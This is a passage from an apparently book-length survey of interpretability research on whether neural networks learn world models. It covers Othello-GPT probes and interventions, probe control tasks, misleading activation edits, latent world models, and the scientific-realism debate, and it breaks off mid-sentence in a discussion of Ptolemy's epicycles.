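The orbit experiments are open to dispute because the positions of isolated planets do not fully determine the forces on them. Othello is a cleaner test. The moves played determine the position, which determines the legal next moves, so it is clear what a correct world model would contain.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. For example, Black can open with C5 because this traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and Black's disc on E5. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

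A game record lists the squares in the order the players filled them. It leaves out colours, captures and passes. A disc can change colour many times, so the colour of D5 at move 40 may depend on most of the moves before it.

### Finding a board in the activations

The idea for *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) came from earlier work on chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues had trained a language model on lists of chess moves. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the position, but the researchers did not examine how the network represented it. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

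Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. The researchers trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On held-out games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the championship version's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

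Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on 1.7 per cent for the synthetic model and 9.4 per cent for the championship model, at each model's best layer. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe were wrong on 25 to 29 per cent.

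The untrained network does this well because its activations still show which squares are filled. Averaged over a whole game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore be wrong on about 27 per cent of squares. Compared with that baseline, the linear probes had learned very little about colour, while the non-linear probes had learned nearly all of it.

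*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe may have computed the board from the moves instead of reading it from the network. The probe's poor results on the untrained network count against this, since that network's activations also contain the moves, but an intervention is a more direct check. Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for it changed to the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

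Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The results on the impossible positions are the stronger evidence, because the training games contained no examples of what to play in them. The network must have computed the moves from the edited board.

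### Why "mine" and "yours" work better

Linear probes succeed on the synthetic model with the labels that Nanda and colleagues used, "mine", "yours" and "empty". The reason is arithmetical. Let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = p × m.

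A network's activations may contain both p and m in easily readable form, but no weighted sum of p and m always equals their product. A linear probe for black and white therefore fails, even though the activations determine every piece's colour.

With the new labels, linear probes correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with 62 per cent for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Each label also corresponds to a direction in activation space, so Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a direction at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way led to 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73. These edits don't depend on a powerful probe, which largely answers the worry about the original experiment.

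A score of 99 per cent still includes a good deal that requires no knowledge of captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a board on which no disc ever changes colour. If f is the accuracy achievable from that simplified board and a is the probe's accuracy, the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes is

(a − f) / (1 − f).

The linear probe's accuracy was 0.99, which closed 92 per cent of the gap between f and perfect accuracy. These figures imply that f is about 0.87, so a record of who placed each disc, ignoring captures, would correctly predict about seven squares in eight. The probe also predicts most of the remaining squares correctly, so the activations do reflect the captures.

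Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the network held more than one copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions from the activations at the end of layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which is chance for three labels. That layer therefore contains only one linearly readable copy of the board, so it is unlikely that the probes found an unused copy while the network used another.

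### A readable board that does not affect the moves

Probes can read the board from a smaller network even when the network does not use it to predict moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks with roughly 91 per cent accuracy. But when the researchers replaced the encoded board with a different one, the one-layer networks' predictions did not change to match it.

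An accuracy of 91 per cent is only slightly above what is possible without any knowledge of captures. The probe may therefore have been reading mostly who placed each disc, which could explain why changing what it read had so little effect. A network with four layers and one attention head did use its representation of the board. In the eight-layer network, the replacement worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. The probes were close to their most accurate in the last two layers, but the replacement had no effect there, presumably because the network had already computed its moves.

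Othello-GPT sometimes identifies the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layers at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and at which the network had identified all the legal moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and increasingly often as the game went on. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so a rough rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in these endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to combine the board with shortcuts that do not need all of it.

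### Seven language models and chess

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic set, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so Li and colleagues' network is not the only one that can learn legal play. Previous training on text often made the models slower to learn the game.

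Yuan and Søgaard also regard their results as stronger evidence that such models learn the board, but this is doubtful. They aligned the final-layer activations of one model with those of another and measured how similar they were, without comparing either with the board. The similarities ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, but the models had been trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions on synthetic games were still illegal between 24 and 38 per cent of the time. Two models can also resemble each other because both encode the recent moves or make the same mistakes. Two illustrations are more relevant to the board. In each, the square whose embedding was closest to that of the predicted move was its neighbour on the board. This suggests that the models learned some of the board's geometry, but it is not evidence that they represent the colours of the discs.

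The same paper lists a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen among those that applied the approach to chess again, this time with probes. Othello is still the game where researchers have examined the internal computation most closely.

### Many local rules

A person would reconstruct an Othello position by replaying the game and updating the board after each move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that Othello-GPT uses a much less tidy collection of heuristics. For example, if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong because it does not depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4. When it is wrong, the network takes longer to settle on the right board, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

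The network predicts legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal only if some line of discs next to it has the right pattern of colours, and Othello has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that responded almost exclusively to small groups of these patterns. The activity of other neurons depended on how many moves the players had made, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely playable early on. Lin's team's best guess was that the network had learned a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it also used a compact algorithm.

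Singh and colleagues turned this into a systematic search by training a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the position. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7). To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off the neurons associated with one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but switching them off usually did not reduce the move's probability this far, so other parts of the network must support it too. One candidate they mention is circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and do not consist of local rules.

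These findings concern how the network computes the board, though they are often taken as evidence against a world model. The rule about A4 changes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4, so it would make no sense without such a record. Readers who replied to Lin and colleagues also questioned whether a collection of local rules is different from an algorithm. The network has only eight layers, so it cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time. One reader observed that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local computations if it ran all its checks at once. On this view, an algorithm would be a short description that generates all the rules, and nobody has yet shown whether the network's rules have one.

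Because the local rules are only usually right, they will fail in unusual positions, whereas a short program for Othello never makes an illegal move. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's predictions were legal in 99.94 per cent of all positions but in only 98.67 per cent of positions that followed a pass, so the error rate after a pass was about twenty times the overall rate. The record does not mark passes, so the network has to infer from the position that the same player moves twice in a row.

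### Random games and championship games

Li and colleagues' two networks have the same design and differ only in their training games. Vafa and colleagues applied their compression, distinction and detour tests to both. They found a much larger difference between the two than the earlier tests had suggested:

| Training games | Illegal top moves | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
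|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Championship | 5.17% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The synthetic model came close to recovering the whole game. For nearly every board in the compression test, it accepted the same continuations regardless of the order of moves that had led there. The championship model failed the test almost every time.

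Vafa and colleagues say the two models perform similarly on the next-move test and the board probes. This is only loosely true, since one model made an illegal prediction about once in 10,000 moves and the other about once in 19. The simpler tests ranked the models correctly but did not show how badly the championship model would do outside familiar lines of play.

Detours reveal errors that the model's own play does not. If errors were independent, a network that made an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time would complete a 60-move game legally only about 4 per cent of the time. Yet every game that the championship model played without detours was valid, probably because its own moves led to familiar positions. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, about 45 per cent of games contain at least one, and 34 per cent of games became invalid. By this estimate, a single detour was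 usually enough to make a game invalid.

The compression and distinction scores are a less fair measure of the championship model. Both tests count a move as accepted only if its probability exceeds 1 per cent, and a good predictor of expert play should give a legal blunder less than that. A predictor of human moves may also need to make different predictions for the same board when it is reached by different routes, because the earlier moves carry information about how strong the players are or which openings they favour. The detours avoid both objections because they count only illegal moves.

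Expert play may not be the main cause of the failure either, because the synthetic model trained on well over a hundred times as many games. In Yuan and Søgaard's results, a GPT-2 trained from scratch on 20,000 games made illegal predictions 27 per cent of the time for synthetic games and 18 per cent for championship games, when tested on the same kind of game it had trained on. With 200,000 synthetic games, the error rate was still 14 per cent. The synthetic model's near-perfect scores therefore depended on a very large dataset, and nobody knows how a network would do with 20 million expert games.

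### Learning new questions about the board

Vafa and colleagues later trained the same five kinds of network as on the lattice on 20 million Othello games and applied their inductive bias probe, with the board as the state. The last column of the table concerns an ordinary task, deciding which colour has more discs. Each arrow runs from a network fine-tuned from random weights to one that first learned to predict moves:

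| Design | Legal top moves | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on disc majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.755 → 0.792 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.786 → 0.901 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.754 → 0.956 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.816 → 0.937 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.821 → 0.970 |

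Training the transformer to predict moves almost perfectly did not improve its R-IB and lowered its D-IB. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

The surprising score of 0.708 for a transformer never trained on Othello probably reflects the structure of the test. Every move fills one square permanently, so two sequences can lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order. A learner that ignored order would therefore get a perfect R-IB even if it had learned nothing about captures. A transformer with random weights is probably fairly insensitive to order, whereas a trained one has to be sensitive to it because order determines which discs flip. The researchers anticipated part of this problem and took all their inputs from 210 ten-move openings that end on the same board. This makes it harder for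 an order-blind learner to tell boards apart, but it does not lower that learner's R-IB. Using these openings also limits the test to positions with at most 14 discs.

So the untrained score is a poor baseline, but the trained transformer's score of 0.703 is still well below 1. On the simplest reading of the scale, about 15 per cent of the time it gave different answers for two move sequences that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of labelled positions from 100 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.624 to 0.853, but its R-IB fell from 0.703 to 0.578. A learner that relied on the board should have improved on both. The transformer seems to have fitted the extra labels partly by using details of the move order.

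### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks were not using the full board, they might have been using a coarser version of it. Vafa and colleagues tested for the next-token partition as they had on the lattice, by splitting D-IB according to whether two boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. All five designs showed a significant gap in this direction, and the transformer's gap was about twice as large as on the five-position lattice.

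In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the complete board. In the results they illustrate, which are for Mamba models, the predicted board often had some discs wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board exactly. They suggest that the networks recover just enough of the board to find the next move.

More ordinary explanations may account for part of both results. Boards with the same legal moves are probably similar in other ways, so a learner guided by overall similarity would also tend to confuse them. Many discs have no effect on the next move, so even random errors in a reconstructed board would sometimes leave the legal moves unchanged. A control with random errors, like the one for the Manhattan map, would show how much of the Othello result is specific to legal moves.

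The disc-majority result is harder to explain if the network retains only the legal moves, because those moves do not determine who has more discs. Learning to predict moves cut the transformer's error on this task from 24.6 to 4.4 per cent. It also helped with other questions about the board. Accuracy rose from 85.5 to 96.5 per cent on whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7 to 99.6 per cent on a question about the discs along the edge.

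Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe predicts this kind of success, because their summary of the two scores, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), correlates with performance on the three tasks. They report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlations have the same sizes but are negative, so networks that scored higher on this summary tended to do worse on the tasks. The untrained RNN has the most influence, because its D-IB of 0.990 gives it by far the highest ratio and it was the worst or nearly the worst on every task. Leaving it out weakens some of the correlations but makes none of them positive. For Othello, these data give no reason to think that a low score on the probe means poor performance on useful new tasks.

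### How far the findings conflict

Researchers on both sides agree that a simple probe can decode the board from the model's activations. The studies of local rules depend on this, since they describe the rules in terms of the squares that probes decode. There is also good evidence that the eight-layer synthetic model uses its board representation, because editing a disc in it changes the predicted moves to match, even in positions that legal play can't reach. The model's shortcuts late in the game limit this claim but don't refute it.

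Neither the activations nor the outputs of the synthetic model follow the next-token partition. Probes can read from the activations the colours of discs that have no bearing on the next move, and a distinction recall of 1.00 requires the network to separate boards by what becomes legal several moves later. At most, the partition describes how networks generalise after fine-tuning.

That leaves a real disagreement about new tasks, where the arbitrary labels and the disc counts point in different directions. One possible explanation lies in the form of the questions. In the notation used earlier, Black has more discs if

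p × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₆₄) > 0,

with m set to zero for empty squares. A network that already encodes every m along its own direction needs only to add them up and take account of whose turn it is. An arbitrary label for each board has no such simple form. The activations also contain much besides the board, including the move number and, as Nanda and colleagues showed, which discs the last move flipped. With only 100 arbitrary labels, fine-tuning can fit the data with any of these and has little reason to prefer the board.

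On this account, predicting moves biases a network towards simple functions of the squares, which is weaker than a bias towards the board itself. Vafa and colleagues could test this by adapting their orbit experiment, which used weighted sums of the state instead of arbitrary labels. For Othello, they could use weighted sums of the 64 squares, ideally on Li and colleagues' original network. The inductive bias results come from a larger, twelve-layer transformer, so the strongest evidence for and against a board representation so far comes from different models.

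## Can inspecting a model's internals supply the proof?

The best evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board came from reading and editing its activations. Its accuracy was weaker evidence, because other structures could have produced nearly the same accuracy. Inspecting a network can therefore rule out explanations that measuring its accuracy cannot. But a successful probe or edit may also have other explanations, and each control experiment rules out only some of them.

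### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to tag words with their part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network from 2018. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

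| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag parts of speech equally well. But the large neural network probe learns random tags almost as easily, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which also helps with memorising tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a new kind of probe that scored as the least selective on control tasks, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. It attributes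 the conflict to the assumption, built into control tasks, that the network's representations cannot themselves encode the random labels.

### Probes that read a correlate

A probe with high selectivity may still be reading something that merely tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect. In a sequence, position often accompanies the property. For example, a probe for the number of black discs on an Othello board could get fairly close by reading the move number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself.

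*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for position. Its probes take an activation from a language model's written reasoning and predict whether copying it into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for activations from early positions, so a probe could beat chance by detecting position alone. The first control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other information about which copies succeed. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes therefore used more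 than position, though they could still have relied on another correlate of success.

Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained network, as they did for Othello, or on a network trained on shuffled sequences. The untrained network shows how much the probe can recover from the input alone. The network trained on shuffled sequences shows how much the probe can recover when the network could learn which tokens tend to occur but not their order.

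### Features that prediction does not seem to need

A small experiment posted online in 2026 used both baselines on seven kinds of sequence, with transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters. Its hypothesis was that a probe can decode a feature if and only if the network needs that feature to predict the next token. For two kinds of sequence, the author published numerical predictions in a public code repository before training the networks, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

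The first test used paths through eight-by-eight mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path started. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The prediction failed because the probe was right 20 per cent of the time on the trained network and 5 per cent on the untrained one.

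The author then suggested that transformers copy early tokens forward whether or not they are useful. The second test used logs from a NASA web server. If the new hypothesis was right, a probe should be able to decode the size category of the first request, which the network could copy, but not a running count of large responses, which it would have to compute. The probe decoded the size category as predicted, with a gap of 17 points. Contrary to the prediction, it also decoded the running count, with a gap of 29 points, or 22 after a control for position.

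The author does not claim that these results carry over to large language models, and gives the copying explanation only about a 40 per cent chance of surviving the next serious test. The author also chose the position control after seeing the results, and had only weak evidence that the networks had learned the mazes and logs well. In addition, a feature considered unnecessary may in fact be useful. If visitors who have already downloaded several large files are more likely to request another, an ideal predictor would keep the count. The failed predictions may therefore reflect the difficulty of guessing what a network needs more than the amount of useless information it stores.

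### Edits that create a new mechanism

Interventions can mislead too, because an edit may produce the expected output through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network takes a number x, computes the activations

h = (x, 0, x),

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

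We now run the network on x = 1 and on x = 3. Along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, we replace the first run's activation component with the second run's. The first run's activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), so its output becomes 3. The edit works by giving h₂ a value that it never has on a real input. It leaves h₃ unchanged, even though it appears to show where the network stores x.

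Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the activations along it produces a desired output. In one component of layer 8, copying along the learned direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while copying the whole component slightly strengthened that preference. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the component's output, copying along the rest removed 13.5 per cent of the preference.

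A direction learned from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same check. Its effect was 140.7 per cent before the removal and 127.5 per cent afterwards. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model came to score the wrong name above the right one on average. So the method can find a direction that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the toy example depends on the choice of axes, because after a suitable rotation the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Their case against the GPT-2 direction therefore depends on what is known about the separate components.

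Edits often produce unnatural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found them with all three common methods they examined. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. An edit that combines the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point produces a point √2 r from the centre, outside the disc. Unnatural activations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, an edit changed the answer by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. They reduced the problem by training edits to produce activations that resemble natural ones with the intended features, but they have no general way to identify the harmful cases.

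Editing the activations to represent Othello boards that legal play can't reach may also make them unnatural. These edits are still good evidence because an accidental mechanism would be unlikely to match the legal moves so closely on a thousand edited boards. For the linear edits, Nanda and colleagues also fitted the directions to the activations, without selecting them for their effect on the output.

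### Results that come from the search

Distributed alignment search does select directions for their effect. To measure how much this matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest.

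A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

They illustrate this with a language model completing a film review. Copying the whole activation at one verb moved the answer 10 per cent as far as replacing the entire input did, while copying only along the learned direction moved it 86 per cent as far. Across six models, they found 4,630 places where copying the whole activation had no clear effect, and copying along the learned direction had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding larger effects. By this standard, the effect of even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction was somewhat inflated, because copying the full residual stream had an effect of 123.6 per cent.

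The search can also succeed too easily if the translation between activations and concepts is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm with the same outputs if the translation can be any invertible function. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough translation can identify the input and supply whatever value the algorithm requires. In experiments, they achieved 100 per cent intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John using language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

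Allowing only linear translations avoids this result but requires assuming that networks store concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. A proof from a network's internals would therefore depend on an assumption about how networks represent concepts, much as the linear identifiability theorem depends on the form of the model.

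### Separating the states from the laws

Finding the right states does not show that a network has learned how they change. Two papers from late 2026 examine this in latent world models, which turn observations into an internal code and predict how an action will change it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state, r(s) its code, f(s, a) the state that follows action a, and f̂ the model's learned rule. Then

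- r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′;
- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

The second condition means that predicting the next code gives the same result as waiting for the next state and encoding it. The first condition is also necessary, because a model that gave every state the same code would meet the second perfectly. But the first condition is not enough by itself. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the motion rule of a perfect simulator, the simulator's states remained perfectly decodable, but a controller that relied on the simulator did worse.

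They tested the first condition with probes for the true state. For the second, they predicted codes several steps ahead and compared them with the codes that the model produced from the real observations. The score for this comparison is an R², which they call latent rollout consistency. In one task, the model had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart. The table shows results for two models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, trained either on the true state or on single images supplemented with the true velocities. It gives the velocity probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets:

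| Model | Input | Consistency at 10 steps | Consistency at 30 steps | Velocity error | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWM | Image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 controlled the pole almost as well from images as from the true state, even though its predictions from images were nearly useless 30 steps ahead. LeWM predicted well from images but controlled the pole badly. Task reward is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is faithful. TD-MPC2 trains a controller along with its world model, and the controller may compensate for bad predictions. LeWM learns without rewards, and a separate planner chooses its actions.

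Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This conclusion fits the models trained on images better than it fits LeWM trained on the true state, which came close to meeting both conditions and also solved the task. The comparison between the models is also slightly uneven, because the consistency test used random actions, which made up half of LeWM's training data, whereas TD-MPC2 learned from its own attempts at the task.

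Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, asked whether TD-MPC2 had learned the equation of a motor-driven pendulum,

θ̈ = −ω² sin θ − γθ̇ + κu.

Here θ is the pendulum's angle, u is the motor's input, and the three terms describe gravity, damping and the motor. The researchers trained 35 models in seven settings and scored their predicted paths. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant the model did no better than assuming the pendulum stays still. They also scored a memoriser, which looked up the most similar recorded state and replayed what followed it.

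The standard models scored 0.58 at ten steps ahead, while the memoriser scored 0.28. The models' advantage was statistically significant in six of the seven settings at ten steps, but in only two at five steps. At 25 steps, the models did worse in most settings than a prediction of no motion. Even the good scores at ten steps do not establish that the models had the right equation. A simulator with the right form of equation but substantially altered coefficients scored 0.59, and some timing errors do not affect the score.

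Francisco and colleagues then edited the models' codes and compared the predicted response with a simulator's. A model that predicted no response would have an error of 1. The average errors were 0.84 to 1.05 at five steps, 1.29 to 1.61 at ten and 1.73 to 2.27 at 25. So although the models matched the pendulum's path for a while, the edits did not show that they had recovered its equation. They might still contain the equation in a non-linear form or outside the directions the researchers edited. The edits also used states outside the training data, where a model may respond badly even if it has learned the right law for familiar conditions.

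### Testing without the answer

Nearly all of these tests depend on knowing the right answer in advance:

| Test | What researchers need to know | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | The true value of the feature | The probe only memorised its labels |
| Probe with a position control | The true value and the likely correlate | The probe read only position |
| Probe compared with an untrained network | The true value | Training added nothing |
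| Intervention compared with copying the whole activation | The feature and its expected effect | The feature has no effect, or the search produced most of it |
| Latent rollout consistency | Only the later observations | The model's predictions disagree with its own later codes |

Knowing the true structure may not be enough, because researchers also have to guess how the network represents it. In the Manhattan model, Beckmann and colleagues found a map and what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. Removing the compass left the model's turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach. A probe for intersections and streets would have missed the compass, which the researchers found by sorting journeys by the direction of the destination.

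*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku transformer that organises the board by the groups of cells to which the rules apply. A separate record for each cell, as in Othello, would have been the more obvious thing to look for. The researchers could test for the grouping because they already knew the rules. Where nobody knows the rules, researchers have no such candidate to test, and the inductive bias probe has the same limit.

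Latent rollout consistency partly avoids the problem because it compares the model's predictions with its own later codes. But it can't detect a model that gives every state the same code, and the probes that would detect this need the true states.

Other methods look for concepts without human labels. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes one that groups tokens according to which of their activations are above or below average. The method starts from one token, gathers others with similar patterns and splits them into clusters, since a word can belong to several groups. It then merges clusters that share at least 90 per cent of their members. Two scores, which also need no human labels, measure whether each concept distinguishes its own members from random words and how much the concepts overlap. Good scores would show that the groups are coherent and distinct, but not that they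 correspond to anything in the world or that the network uses them.

Sparse autoencoders, a more widely used approach, rewrite each activation pattern as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which brings human concepts back in. This step can mislead them. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which strongly activating examples from different datasets led to conflicting interpretations of the same neuron. Researchers can intervene on an unnamed direction to show that it affects the output, but they can't tell whether the effect is correct until they know what the direction represents.

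## Do more accurate models converge on true concepts?

To inspect a network, researchers need some idea of what to look for. They would not need one if models developed the right concepts as they became more accurate, because the most accurate models in a field would then all organise it in the same, correct way. Philosophers have long argued about whether scientific theories converge like this, and more recently researchers have looked for such convergence in neural networks.

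### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In 1846, for example, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. If nothing like gravity existed, this would have been an extraordinary coincidence.

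Bas van Fraassen replied to the no-miracles argument in 1980 that successful theories are no more miraculous than well-adapted animals, because scientists discard the failures. His reply applies even more directly to neural networks, since training adjusts a network until it predicts well. This selection can explain why a network predicts well on data from the same source as its training data, whatever its concepts are. It does much less to explain how Newton's law of gravitation, which he worked out from known bodies, led astronomers to an unknown one. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore weaker support for the no-miracles argument than success on a new kind of problem.

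But even a false theory can make a surprising new prediction that turns out to be correct. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day but whose central entities do not exist. One was the theory that light is a wave in the ether, an elastic substance filling all space. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a small disc would have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd until François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

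John Worrall answered Laudan in 1989 with structural realism. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects carried over into James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which has electric and magnetic fields where Fresnel had a vibrating ether. Worrall concluded that a theory's success is evidence for the relations it describes, but not for its account of what stands in those relations.

### What survived of Ptolemy's astronomy

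In Ptolemy's second-century astronomy, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. The Earth stands still near the deferent's centre. Astronomers used this system to predict the planets' positions for about 1,400 years, although planets do not move on epicycles.

The two circles nevertheless correspond to something. Let **m** be the position of Mars measured from the Sun, and **e** the position of the Earth. Seen from the Earth, Mars is at

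**m** − **e**.

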